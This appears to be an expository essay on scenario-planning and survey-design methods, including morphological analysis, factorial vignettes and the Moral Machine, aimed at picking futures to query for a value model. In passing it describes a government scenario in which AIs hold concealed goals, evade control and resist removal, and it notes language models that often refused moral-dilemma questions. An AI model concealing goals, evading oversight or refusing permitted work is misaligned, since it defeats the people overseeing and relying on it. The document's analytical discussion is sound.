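*Exploring the Use of Scenarios* warns that on-or-off labels easily lead to one good scenario, one bad one and a version of the status quo. The book recommends describing each end of an axis with three or four features instead of a single word. That probably produces better stories, but it makes the answers harder to interpret because several things change together.

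A published matrix may also be a poor guide to how the planners produced their stories. Textbooks treat the axes as the basis for a set of scenarios. Van Asselt and van 't Klooster (2010) studied experts at work for five years and concluded in *Foresight in Action* that professionals often use scenarios in ways starkly at odds with theory. A team that wants to use existing scenarios as queries should therefore check what each story contains rather than rely on its position in the matrix.

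### Empty cells in climate research

Climate researchers use a larger matrix. One axis has five shared socioeconomic pathways, which are accounts of how populations, economies and politics might develop this century. The other has levels of radiative forcing in 2100, which measures how strongly human activity is heating the planet, in watts per square metre. Researchers test each cell by using models of energy, land use and the economy to look for a way that society could reach that level of forcing.

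Some cells turned out to be empty. In results Keywan Riahi and colleagues published in 2017, no model could limit forcing to 2.6 in a world of regional rivalry, and only the pathway with rapid growth based on fossil fuels reached 8.5. Someone writing scenarios without a model could easily have written a convincing account of a combination that no model could produce. Researchers also ran several models on the same pathways, and the differences between the results gave some idea of how much the two axes leave undetermined.

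An empty cell might still be worth asking about. The models failed to reach 2.6 under regional rivalry partly because the researchers assumed that hostile countries would adopt climate policies late and unevenly. An optimizer with options that those governments lack might reach it. Before discarding a cell as infeasible, a team should check whether that judgment depends on physical limits or on assumptions about what people will do.

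### Five AI futures for the British government

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six axes, which it calls critical uncertainties. Each has a scale from 1 to 5.

| Axis | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolize the most advanced AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
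| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and less severe |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI is everywhere in business and daily life, with a lot of autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly assists workers, and many new roles appear | AI replaces large numbers of workers |
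| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Nations still compete but agree on shared standards |

The office first used this method in 2023, with five axes whose extremes gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible and incoherent ones using morphological analysis, a technique for matrices with many factors, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office gave labour displacement its own axis to distinguish how widely people use AI from how it affects their jobs. This edition's six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, and it again has five scenarios.

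AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues at its current rate in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off. Take-Off is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything. It also has an arms race, concentrated control of the best systems, and AIs with concealed goals and significant control over critical systems. A respondent who rated it 1 out of 10 could be objecting to any of these features. A value model trained only on ratings of these five scenarios could easily learn that people dislike very capable AI, because no scenario describes such AI as safe and widely shared.

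The Government Office for Science acknowledges another missing combination. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, although laws, culture or strict limits on access could keep adoption low. People might well want a society that has very capable AI and chooses to use it sparingly, but asking them about the five scenarios would not reveal that preference.

The office also left out any intervention by the UK government, because it wanted departments to be able to test policies against the scenarios. It notes that the axes don't explicitly focus on social effects such as loneliness, inequality and job satisfaction, although the stories touch on some of them. No axis represents whether later generations could undo what happens. Take-Off comes closest to covering this, since AI systems that resist control might be hard to remove.

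The ends of each scale mark the limits of what the office considers plausible by 2030. Even at 5 on security, for example, some misuse continues. These limits are sensible for a civil servant planning a few years ahead, but an optimizer can search for options beyond both ends of every scale.

The scenarios can still serve their purpose, since the office does not present them as exhaustive and encourages departments to write more specific versions for their own policy areas. A team collecting judgments could keep the six axes and write the missing combinations, starting with very capable AI that is also secure and widely available.

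### Why planners keep the set small

Planners have good reasons to write only a few scenarios. Wack at first let his team consider any logically possible scenario, but he later decided this produced too many to be effective. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Shell's early sets had six or seven scenarios. By the mid-1970s three was common, but managers tended to pick the middle one as their best guess. From 1989 the norm was two, which made the scenarios easier to use and remember.

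This defence mostly doesn't apply to queries. Managers have to keep a whole set of scenarios in mind while they discuss strategy, but a respondent can judge one future or one pair and then forget it. Different people can also answer different queries, so a team can ask about hundreds of futures without anyone reading them all. The managers' habit of choosing the middle scenario could still appear if respondents see three futures at once, because some may think the middle one looks like a safe compromise.

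A better argument for the method is that stories include details that the axes leave out. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and have become less motivated to form relationships with other people. None of the six axes measures loneliness, but a respondent who reads the full story can react to it. If the value model works from the full text, it might learn from that reaction. But it would need otherwise similar stories with and without AI companions to separate their effect from that of everything else in Slow Burn.

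Shell also used interviews to learn which details matter to people. Its top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, so Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, introduced long interviews about their concerns and hopes. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent six months conducting more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each. Before naming any factors, a team building a value model could interview a few dozen respondents and ask what they would want to know about a future before agreeing to live in it. Some would probably ask whether they could change their minds later, and the team could then add reversibility to its list of factors.

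## Morphological analysis and the choice of a small diverse set

Morphological analysis keeps every factor a team has named instead of cutting the list to two axes. The team forms every combination of the factors' levels, discards those it considers impossible, and chooses its scenarios from the rest.

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American physicist and astronomer, developed morphological analysis at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) traces its later uses from engineering design to policy analysis and creative writing. *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios* (Seeve, 2018) dates its first use for scenarios to 1971, when Rhyne introduced a version called Field Anomaly Relaxation.

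### From factors to a field

Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, sets out Zwicky's procedure in five steps.

1. State the problem as exactly as possible.
2. Break it into factors, and give each factor levels that cover every possibility without overlapping.
3. Form every configuration. Together these make up the morphological field.
4. Remove the inconsistent configurations.
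5. Select the best of those that remain.

Step 4, consistency assessment, works on pairs of levels because a large field has too many configurations to read through. An assessor judges whether two levels could occur in the same future and, if not, removes every configuration that contains both. The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of configurations.

| Field | Configurations | Pairs of levels |
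|---|---|---|
| 4 factors, 3 levels each | 81 | 54 |
| 6 factors, 4 levels each | 4,096 | 240 |
| 10 factors, 3 levels each | 59,049 | 405 |
| 10 factors, 4 levels each | 1,048,576 | 720 |

For a very small field, checking pairs of levels saves no work over checking whole combinations. For example, the five axes behind the British government's 2023 scenarios for AI have 40 pairs of levels but only 32 combinations.

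Suppose an assessor works through the 54 pairs in the example about work, wealth, privacy and lifespan, and decides that "most adults have paid jobs" cannot go with "no fixed limit" on lifespan, because a society able to stop ageing would surely have automated most work. Nine configurations contain that pair, one for each combination of wealth and privacy, so removing them leaves 72. The assessor then rules out "roughly equal" wealth together with "authorities see everything at all times", reasoning that people with that much power always enrich themselves. Nine configurations contain this pair too, but one of them, 1-1-3-3, has already been removed, so 64 remain.

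Both decisions are guesses about how societies behave. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) separates three kinds of constraint: logical contradictions, combinations that seem highly improbable, and normative constraints, which exclude combinations on grounds such as ethics. Ritchey advises using normative constraints with care. A team building a value model has good reason to rule out only logical contradictions. Respondents can't judge a future that contradicts itself, but an improbable one may be worth asking about, like the empty cells in climate research. Applying normative constraints would be circular, because the team would be answering the question it intends to ask respondents. By this standard the assessor should not have struck any of the 54 pairs, because none is a contradiction in terms.

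### How a few judgments remove most of a field

Ritchey reports that consistency assessment can shrink a typical field by 90 or even 99 percent. A minority of inconsistent pairs can be enough to do this, because a configuration survives only if all of its pairs do. If assessors struck out one pair in ten at random, a configuration with four factors, which has six pairs, would have a 53 percent chance of surviving. With ten factors there are 45 pairs, and the chance falls to 0.9 percent.

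Mistakes compound in the same way. If assessors wrongly rule out one in every hundred sound pairs, a field with ten factors will lose, on average, 36 percent of its sound configurations.

Some of these mistakes will be systematic, because assessors can draw only on known societies. Two centuries ago, many educated people would probably have ruled out any future that combined "every adult can vote" with "property is secure". A future can look inconsistent merely because nobody has lived in anything like it, and people have no judgments from ordinary experience about such futures.

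Striking pairs also makes factors vary together. Suppose the assessors believe that wealth becomes more concentrated as jobs disappear, and strike the six pairs in which the work level and the wealth level have different numbers. The two levels then match in all 27 remaining configurations. A team could ask thousands of people about all 27 and still not learn whether they object to joblessness or to concentrated wealth. The storyteller in the two-by-two example created the same confusion through habit, but here it would result from a careful procedure with 54 recorded judgments.

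### Conflicts among three levels

Pair judgments also miss conflicts that appear only when three levels are combined. For example, a future might have paid jobs for most adults, roughly equal wealth, and no fixed limit on lifespan. Any two of these seem compatible. With all three, someone who had saved from wages for 300 years would presumably own far more than someone who had just started work, unless taxes kept removing the difference.

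An assessor who thinks this conflict is real has no good way to record it. Three configurations contain all three conflicting levels, one for each level of privacy. Striking any one of the pairs would remove those three, but also six others that the assessor considers fine.

The obvious remedy is to judge triples, but the number of judgments grows quickly. Four factors with three levels each have 108 triples, which is more than the 81 configurations, so the team might as well read each configuration whole. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, calculate that ten factors with four levels each would need 7,680 judgments of triples, compared with 720 of pairs. They suggest judging triples only for a few factors that seem likely to interact. Three factors with four levels each would need 64 judgments of triples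 instead of 48 of pairs.

### Security challenges to Norway

Johansen gives an unusually complete account of an analysis that a small group of experts carried out for the Norwegian Chief of Defence. The group wanted a set of classes covering every external challenge to Norway's security. It used four factors: the actor (4 levels, from a state down to individuals), the actor's goal (4 levels, from regime change down to economic gain), the method (8 levels) and the means (6 levels).

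This field has 768 configurations and 176 pairs of levels. The group judged about two-thirds of the pairs inconsistent, which left 12 configurations, less than 2 percent of the field. The group then merged similar configurations into six classes.

| Class | Surviving configurations | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | A state takes part of the territory with large forces to win political concessions |
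| Limited attack | 3 | A state uses limited force for the same purpose |
| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | A state relies on displays of force or economic sanctions |
| Terrorist attack | 3 | A network or individuals attack infrastructure or the population for political ends |
| Criminality | 2 | A business or individuals break the law for money |
| Military peacetime operations | 1 | A state exercises its forces or gathers intelligence |

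Johansen describes the classes as all-encompassing and says that the surviving configurations contain all possible security challenges to Norway. This is hard to accept given the paper's own details.

No surviving configuration contains regime change. The group reasoned that overthrowing the Norwegian government would require military control of the whole country. It considered Russia the only state that might have a motive to attempt this, and judged that Russia lacked the capacity, given how long a build-up would take and how Norway and NATO could respond. It therefore struck the pair "state" and "military control over entire territory", which eliminated all the configurations with regime change as the goal. There were 192 of these, a quarter of the original field. The judgment about Russia may have been sound, but it's a forecast about one country's army, and it removed the worst outcome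 on the list. The reasoning also excludes the possibility that a foreign power could bring down a government through subversion rather than occupation.

The treatment of companies is odd as well. Johansen explains that a business could matter to national security by putting economic pressure on a government. Yet the group judged businesses incompatible with the goal of political concessions, and the only business left in the six classes is one that breaks the law for money. A large company that lawfully threatens to withdraw an essential service unless parliament changes a law fits none of the classes. A state that steals for profit doesn't fit either, because the group also ruled out the pair "state" and "economic gain".

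Other gaps existed before anyone judged a pair. The group started with only four types of actor, though Johansen acknowledges that there are unlimited possible types between a state and an individual. The field also has no place for threats without an actor, such as pandemics.

Johansen concedes in the conclusion that nobody can be certain the analysis has exhausted the possibilities, and recommends testing how the outcome changes when individual judgments change. "All-encompassing" is therefore best read as a claim about the field, that every configuration in it either belongs to a class or was ruled out by a recorded judgment. The record is still valuable because an outsider can look up why regime change is missing and dispute the reason, which is much harder to do with an embedding.

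Defence planners also add a second tier, writing several specific cases within each generic class that differ in scope, timing and direction of attack. This would suit a value model too. A team could write several versions of each configuration with different incidental details. If respondents rated two versions of 3-1-1-3 very differently, something outside the four factors would have to explain the difference.

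### Three configurations that share nothing

Hundreds or thousands of configurations may remain after the assessment, and a team has to choose among them. If distance is again the number of differing factors, each pair in a set of three configurations can differ on at most four factors, so the three distances add up to at most 12.

The set 1-1-1-1, 2-2-2-2 and 3-3-3-3 reaches that maximum, and so does the set 1-3-1-2, 2-1-2-3 and 3-2-3-1. There are 216 such sets, because the levels of wealth, privacy and lifespan can each be matched to the three levels of work in six ways. If the assessor strikes the two pairs from the earlier example, 96 of these sets remain, so maximum diversity alone doesn't determine which set to use.

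The tied sets make very different queries. The first contrasts a world of jobs, equality, privacy and ordinary lifespans with one in which almost nobody works, a few owners hold nearly everything, authorities see everything and lifespans have no limit. Most people would probably prefer the first world, and the team would not know why. The second set mixes attractive and unattractive levels, so the choices are harder and more interesting.

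No set of three futures is enough to fit even a simple value model. A model that adds up separate scores for each factor has a baseline and two numbers per factor to estimate, nine in total, from only three ratings.

### Published objectives for diverse sets

Scenario Diversity Analysis searches a field for the set of scenarios that differ most from one another. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, designed it to correct two common faults. Some sets stay close to business as usual, and others mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. They applied the method to the storylines behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios and found that the storylines could have been more diverse.

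Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, later assessed six major global sets, which did relatively well. They also found a trade-off between covering more of the space and avoiding redundant scenarios. The running example has the same trade-off, because adding any fourth configuration to 1-1-1-1, 2-2-2-2 and 3-3-3-3 repeats four levels and lowers the average number of differing factors from 4 to 3.33. But the fourth configuration can add up to five pairs of levels that the first three lack. Planners who want maximum diversity might leave it out, while a team that wants to know how levels combine has reason to include it. Designs that cover every pair of levels go further in this direction.

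The 216 tied sets leave open whose idea of diversity should decide between them. Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, try to make the choice robust to doubts about how a team has framed its factors and levels, and about which combinations stakeholders would consider diverse. According to Seeve, their program returns several sets, maximizing the differences both between scenarios within each set and between the sets, so stakeholders can choose among real alternatives. All the sets come from the same field, though, so none can contain a factor that nobody listed. CGIAR, an international partnership for agricultural research, used the program with its partners to develop regional scenarios about environmental change, food security and livelihoods.

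Seeve also criticizes both methods for measuring distance by the numbers assigned to levels, as if level 3 were twice as far from level 1 as level 2 is. That is defensible for privacy, where the levels run from more to less, but it makes no sense for a factor such as who governs. If the levels are "an elected parliament", "citizens chosen by lot" and "an AI system", listing them in another order would change which scenarios count as different.

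Numerical distances can also favor sets that leave out the middle levels. Suppose a team chooses four scenarios and adds up the differences between every pair on one three-level factor. Two scenarios at level 1 and two at level 3 give a total of 8, while a set that includes all three levels gives at most 7. If the team instead counts the pairs whose levels differ, the set with all three levels scores higher, with 5 pairs against 4.

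A newer method searches a computer simulation instead of relying on hand-made fields. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The optimizer found scenario sets that were more diverse, plausible and comprehensive than those from scenario matrices, generic archetypes or clustering. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers designed it to maximize those three qualities. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) combined diversity with a search for scenarios in which plans fail.

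### The Aalto method

Seeve and Vilkkumaa, of Aalto University in Finland, object to ruling out a future because of a single inconsistent pair of factor levels. In their method, assessors rate each pair from −3 (strongly inconsistent) to 3 (strongly consistent), and a configuration's consistency is the average over all its pairs. With four factors, a configuration with one pair at −3 and five at 1 averages 0.33, so it ranks above a configuration whose pairs all score 0.

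Averaging keeps some unusual futures from being rejected, but it can also let a real contradiction through. Ten factors give 45 pairs, and if one pair is rated −3 and the other 44 are rated 1, the average is still 0.91. Seeve and Vilkkumaa offer an alternative scale whose lowest rating is minus infinity, so one such pair rules out the whole scenario. A team could reserve that rating for logical contradictions and use ordinary numbers for everything else.

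The next step is to compute the average for every configuration and keep the most consistent ones, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000. Seeve and Vilkkumaa wrote an algorithm that does this for 14 factors with four levels each, about 268 million configurations, in under ten seconds on a laptop.

They then look for the smallest set that includes every level of every factor at least once. With three levels per factor, the smallest sets are exactly the sets of three configurations in which no two share a level, so all 216 would tie. The algorithm breaks the tie by choosing the set whose least consistent member is most consistent. In an example about an electricity company, it chooses four configurations that all score 2.33 over a set with a higher average (2.42) whose weakest members score 2. This tie-break is questionable for a value model, because it favours whatever the assessors found easiest to imagine.

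The method also draws a map, so that people without mathematical training can see the surviving configurations and choose by hand. It uses multiple correspondence analysis, a technique for plotting items described by categories instead of quantities. The distance *d* between configurations *a* and *b* is given by

*d*² = (1/*J*) Σₘ (*z*ₐₘ − *z*ᵦₘ)² / *p*ₘ

where *J* is the number of factors, *z*ₐₘ is 1 if configuration *a* contains level *m* and 0 if it doesn't, and *p*ₘ is the share of surviving configurations that contain that level. Dividing by *p*ₘ makes rare levels count for more. In the full field of 81, every level has a share of one third, so each factor on which two configurations differ adds 1.5 to *d*². Now suppose filtering leaves unlimited lifespans in 5 percent of the survivors and 80-year lifespans in half of them. A difference between those two levels adds 5.5, almost as much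 as differences on all four factors would have added before. The map therefore draws attention to futures that the filter nearly eliminated, though it cannot show any that are gone.

Flattening so many dimensions onto a page loses much of the variation between configurations. In the method's main application, the map captured about 31 percent of it. Two of the five scenarios the team chose differed mostly in ways the map didn't show, so the software also displays a point's full list of levels when a user clicks on it.

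That application was for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which works to keep production and infrastructure running in a crisis. In 2017 it developed scenarios for 2030 with the consultancy Capful. The project group chose ten factors with four levels each, Capful's staff rated the 720 pairs of levels, and the organization's representatives discussed the ratings and revised some. The algorithm kept the 10,000 most consistent of about a million combinations.

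At that point the optimization could have returned four combinations that covered all 40 levels. But the organization wanted five scenarios, some with levels that might not appear in any of the 10,000, so the team chose by hand on the map. The filter evidently could have removed possibilities the organization cared about, and the organization noticed because it had its own ideas about what should be included.

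The evidence that the method works is mostly informal comments. Participants liked being able to keep all ten factors and found pairs easy to judge. The results became the basis for contingency plans in individual industries. Seeve and Vilkkumaa don't compare the five scenarios with scenarios chosen another way, and nobody used the five to predict how a respondent would judge other futures.

### Correlations in place of levels

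Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025), in *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, argue that the whole approach has deeper problems. (Their method is not the one from Aalto University.) The division into levels is often arbitrary, experts must make many judgments, and analysts rarely check afterwards whether they were right.

This method replaces each factor's levels with a continuous scale on which 0 is the expected outcome and −2 and 2 are the extremes. It assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve and needs only one correlation for each pair of factors. That means 6 numbers instead of 54 for the running example, and 45 instead of 720 for ten factors. The chosen scenarios lie along the principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for the most variation. Analysts can compare the correlations with what happened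 once the target year arrives, which may be many years away.

The saving is attractive, but the method carries correlations between factors into the scenarios it picks. Suppose experts estimate a correlation of 0.8 between joblessness and concentrated wealth. The first principal component runs from a future with plenty of jobs and little concentration of wealth to one with the reverse. A scenario two standard deviations along it puts both factors 1.9 standard deviations above their means, close to the extreme. Along the second component, one factor rises as the other falls, and a scenario two standard deviations along it puts them at only 0.63 and −0.63. Respondents would therefore see extreme futures only where the two factors move together. A value model trained on their answers would have to extrapolate to an extreme future with almost no jobs and widely shared wealth, which an optimizer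 might well propose.

### Adding reversibility to the field

Omissions from a field are easy to repair once somebody notices them. If the team decides, based on interviews, to add reversibility as a fifth factor, with the levels "later generations can change the arrangement" and "nobody can", the field grows from 81 configurations to 162, and the assessors have 24 more pairs to judge.

One of those pairs joins "people decide who sees their data" with "nobody can change the arrangement". An assessor could easily strike it, reasoning that people with that much freedom can always change their laws. That would delete 27 configurations, including the permanent version of 3-1-1-3, the world of leisure, equality, privacy and very long lives. The team would then never ask about the future that an optimizer is likely to choose, even though it had named the right factor. To guard against this, the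 team could keep the list of struck pairs and spend part of its budget asking about the deleted configurations that respondents can still make sense of.

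## Factorial vignettes and coverage of interactions

A team can also use a morphological field to plan a survey. If people judge many short descriptions that vary the factors independently, the team can estimate how much each factor affects their judgments. Sociologists call these descriptions vignettes and the method a factorial survey.

### Nine cards per person

Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, describe a survey in Vienna about whether women and men should earn the same for the same job. They expected a direct question to produce politically correct answers, so each respondent instead got nine cards describing employees and put a fair monthly income on each. The cards varied education, experience, industry and parental leave at three levels each, giving 81 combinations, as in the running example. Each card had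 a male and a female version, but each respondent saw only one sex, which made the survey's purpose hard to guess.

Nobody rated all 81 vignettes. Steiner and colleagues divided them into nine sets of nine so that they could still estimate the effect of every factor and every pair of factors. They could not fully separate some joint effects of three factors from differences between the sets, but they consider joint effects of three or more factors rarely important. Drawing the sets at random would have been easier, but *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* warns that chance then determines which effects get mixed together, so the analysis relies heavily on the assumption that factors don't interact.

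The cards also paired each of the nine occupations with one fixed surname, and the researchers realized only afterwards that names such as Weber (weaver) and Schmidt (smith) might influence the answers. They think any effect was negligible. A language model writing out 81 futures could easily introduce a larger effect through recurring patterns in its writing, as the storyteller did in the two-by-two example.

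### Main effects and interactions

A full factorial design contains every combination of levels. The table shows such a design for three of the four factors, each with two levels. The ratings, out of 10, are invented.

| Work | Wealth | Privacy | Rating | In the half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most have jobs | Roughly equal | People decide | 8 | yes |
| Most have jobs | Roughly equal | Authorities see everything | 7 | |
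| Most have jobs | A few owners | People decide | 6 | |
| Most have jobs | A few owners | Authorities see everything | 5 | yes |
| Almost nobody does | Roughly equal | People decide | 8 | |
| Almost nobody does | Roughly equal | Authorities see everything | 7 | yes |
| Almost nobody does | A few owners | People decide | 2 | yes |
| Almost nobody does | A few owners | Authorities see everything | 1 | |

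The main effect of a factor is the average difference in rating between its levels. Here equal wealth raises the rating by 4 points, jobs by 2 and privacy by 1. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Jobs don't change the rating where wealth is equal, but they raise it by 4 points where a few owners hold nearly everything.

Suppose the team can ask about only the four futures marked "yes". These four form a fractional factorial design, in which each level appears twice and each pair of levels appears once. Although the design looks fair, the two futures with privacy now average 5 and the two with surveillance average 6, so people seem to prefer surveillance by a point.

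This happens because, in these four futures, people control their data only when jobs and equal wealth are both present or both absent. Any interaction between jobs and wealth therefore looks like an effect of privacy. Statisticians measure the interaction as half the difference between the two effects of jobs, (0 − 4)/2 = −2, so the estimate for privacy is 1 − 2 = −1. The other four futures would have given 1 + 2 = 3.

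A value model that adds up the three main effects fits the four answers perfectly. It gives its highest score, 9, to a world with jobs, equality and total surveillance, which people would rate 7. The same world with privacy would get an 8.

Statisticians call this problem confounding or aliasing. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that in this kind of half-fraction, every main effect is inseparable from the interaction of the other two factors. Anyone who uses such a design has to assume that the interactions are small, an assumption the handbook calls sparsity of effects.

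### The price of separating effects

Statisticians grade fractional designs by resolution. Kleinewiese (2022), in *New Methodical Findings on D-Efficient Factorial Survey Designs*, gives the usual definitions.

- At resolution III, analysts can separate main effects from one another, but not from all two-way interactions.
- At resolution IV, they can also separate main effects from two-way interactions, but not all two-way interactions from one another.
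- At resolution V, they can separate all main effects and two-way interactions.

Kleinewiese also searched for the smallest designs with a D-efficiency above 90. D-efficiency rescales the determinant from D-optimal design so that a perfectly balanced set of vignettes scores 100. The middle columns show how many two-way interactions she told the software to keep separate.

| Possible vignettes | Resolution III | One or three interactions | Five interactions | Resolution V |
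|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| 512 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |

Sixteen vignettes are enough for main effects in all three cases, even though the largest collection is four times the size of the smallest. Separating the interactions takes 8 to 16 times as many. Market researchers mostly use resolution III and social scientists resolution IV, but Kleinewiese recommends resolution V wherever it is feasible. She also found that some designs that should have had resolution IV did not, because the software had kept the requested interactions separate but mixed others with main effects. What a design confounds is therefore worth checking before anyone answers it.

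### Forty million decisions about a car

The Moral Machine is probably the largest factorial survey of values. It is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They varied nine factors:

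- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- crossing legally or illegally
- higher or lower social status
- fit or less fit
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving.

Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session. Two dilemmas focused on each of six factors (species, number, age, status, fitness and gender), and one was entirely random. The software varied the other three factors at random in every dilemma.

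There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, excluding the entirely random ones, so even 40 million decisions cover them thinly and unevenly. About 8,300 of the dilemmas concern age and 21 million concern the number of lives, based on the counts that Awad and colleagues give. If visitors finished their sessions, each age dilemma got over 700 decisions on average, and each dilemma about the number of lives got 0.3.

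Awad and colleagues therefore estimated average effects instead of a value for each dilemma. They used a method from *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) that measures how much one attribute changes the chance that respondents choose an option, averaged over the other attributes. The chance of being spared was 0.49 higher for the younger group than for the older one, which means visitors spared the younger group about three times out of four. For staying on course, the difference was only 0.06. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans, more lives and the young.

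These preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France.

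Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the visitors chose to take part and so may not represent their countries. They also acknowledge that the dilemmas left out uncertainty about who the characters were and what would happen to them.

The size of an effect also depends on the dilemmas in the survey. Age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. Awad and colleagues expect that giving equal weight to dilemmas between similar groups would halve the effects of age and four other factors, even though nobody's values would have changed. Similarly, jobs are worth 2 points on average in the table of eight futures, but they would be worth 3.6 if nine in ten of the futures had concentrated wealth. An optimizer may well produce a different mix of futures from the survey's, and the survey average would then be the wrong number to use.

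### Choices the survey did not offer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that the Moral Machine found a preference for unequal treatment because it didn't let people choose equal treatment. They surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent saved the women. When others could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9 percent did.

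Bigman and Gray also note that the Moral Machine left out factors including race, religion and disability. If it had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but that would not mean people want cars that discriminate by race.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording of the equality option. The other two options specified whom the car would kill, while this one referred only to treating lives equally. The wording "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been just as accurate and much less attractive. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but it remained high for gender, at 92.6 percent.

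Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each factor, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. Most of these answers agreed with the choices in the dilemmas. Social status was the one clear exception: people had favoured higher-status characters in the dilemmas but put the slider in the middle. The sliders are not an independent check, because visitors had just answered the dilemmas and each slider started at an estimate based on their choices.

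Whether age should count remains unresolved. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while slider responses clearly favoured the young. Paulo and Bigman later argued that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways, so even the option to treat people equally needs a more careful definition. A team asking about futures should at least let people say that a factor should not count. Otherwise its value model may treat a small bias as a considered preference.

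### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Researchers now use the Moral Machine to test language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models match human preferences more closely and that the improvement follows a power law. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) gives the models personas.

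*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) goes further by fine-tuning agents to follow particular preferences and then comparing their choices with the public's. It used the human decisions for comparison rather than training, but a factorial survey could supply the data to train a value model. The researchers had to work around models that often refused to answer.

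Matching people's average preferences is a fairly loose test of a model. In the table of eight futures, a model with the three correct main effects and no interaction would match every average exactly but still be off by a point on each future.

### Covering arrays

Software testers have a similar problem because they can't try every combination of settings, so they use covering arrays. A covering array of strength *t* is a list of tests that includes, for every set of *t* factors, each combination of their levels at least once.

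Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with two operating systems, two processors and two internet protocols. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of settings. Those four tests have the same structure as the misleading half of the eight futures. They work for software because a tester who sees a crash can run more tests to find the cause. With four ratings, a baseline and three main effects fit any four numbers perfectly, so a researcher would see no sign that something was wrong.

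In the running example, nine scenarios can include every pair of levels:

1-1-1-1, 1-2-2-3, 1-3-3-2, 2-1-2-2, 2-2-3-1, 2-3-1-3, 3-1-3-3, 3-2-1-2, 3-3-2-1.

This is one of the sets with a covering radius of 1 from the discussion of k-center. Each scenario contains six pairs, and no pair repeats, so the nine scenarios contain all 54 possible pairs. Each also contains four triples, so the nine contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples. For example, the only scenario that combines almost no work with equal wealth is 3-1-3-3, where authorities see everything. A respondent who hates it may be objecting to the surveillance, and the list has no private version to compare it with.

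Every pair must also be possible. If the assessors ruled out some pairs during consistency assessment, the array has to avoid them, and the remaining scenarios will no longer be balanced.

### How many conditions trigger a software failure

Testing every pair of conditions would be enough if no failure needed more than two. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, collected evidence on how many conditions failures need. For example, if a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the failure needs two conditions.

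In 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered over 70 percent of the documented failures. Kuhn and colleagues also examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system, and found that no failure in any of the software they reviewed needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same maximum for thousands of failure reports.

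Pairs were less reliable in some systems. When another team tested planning software for a NASA spacecraft, pairs revealed over 80 percent of the bugs that affected whether the software found a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface.

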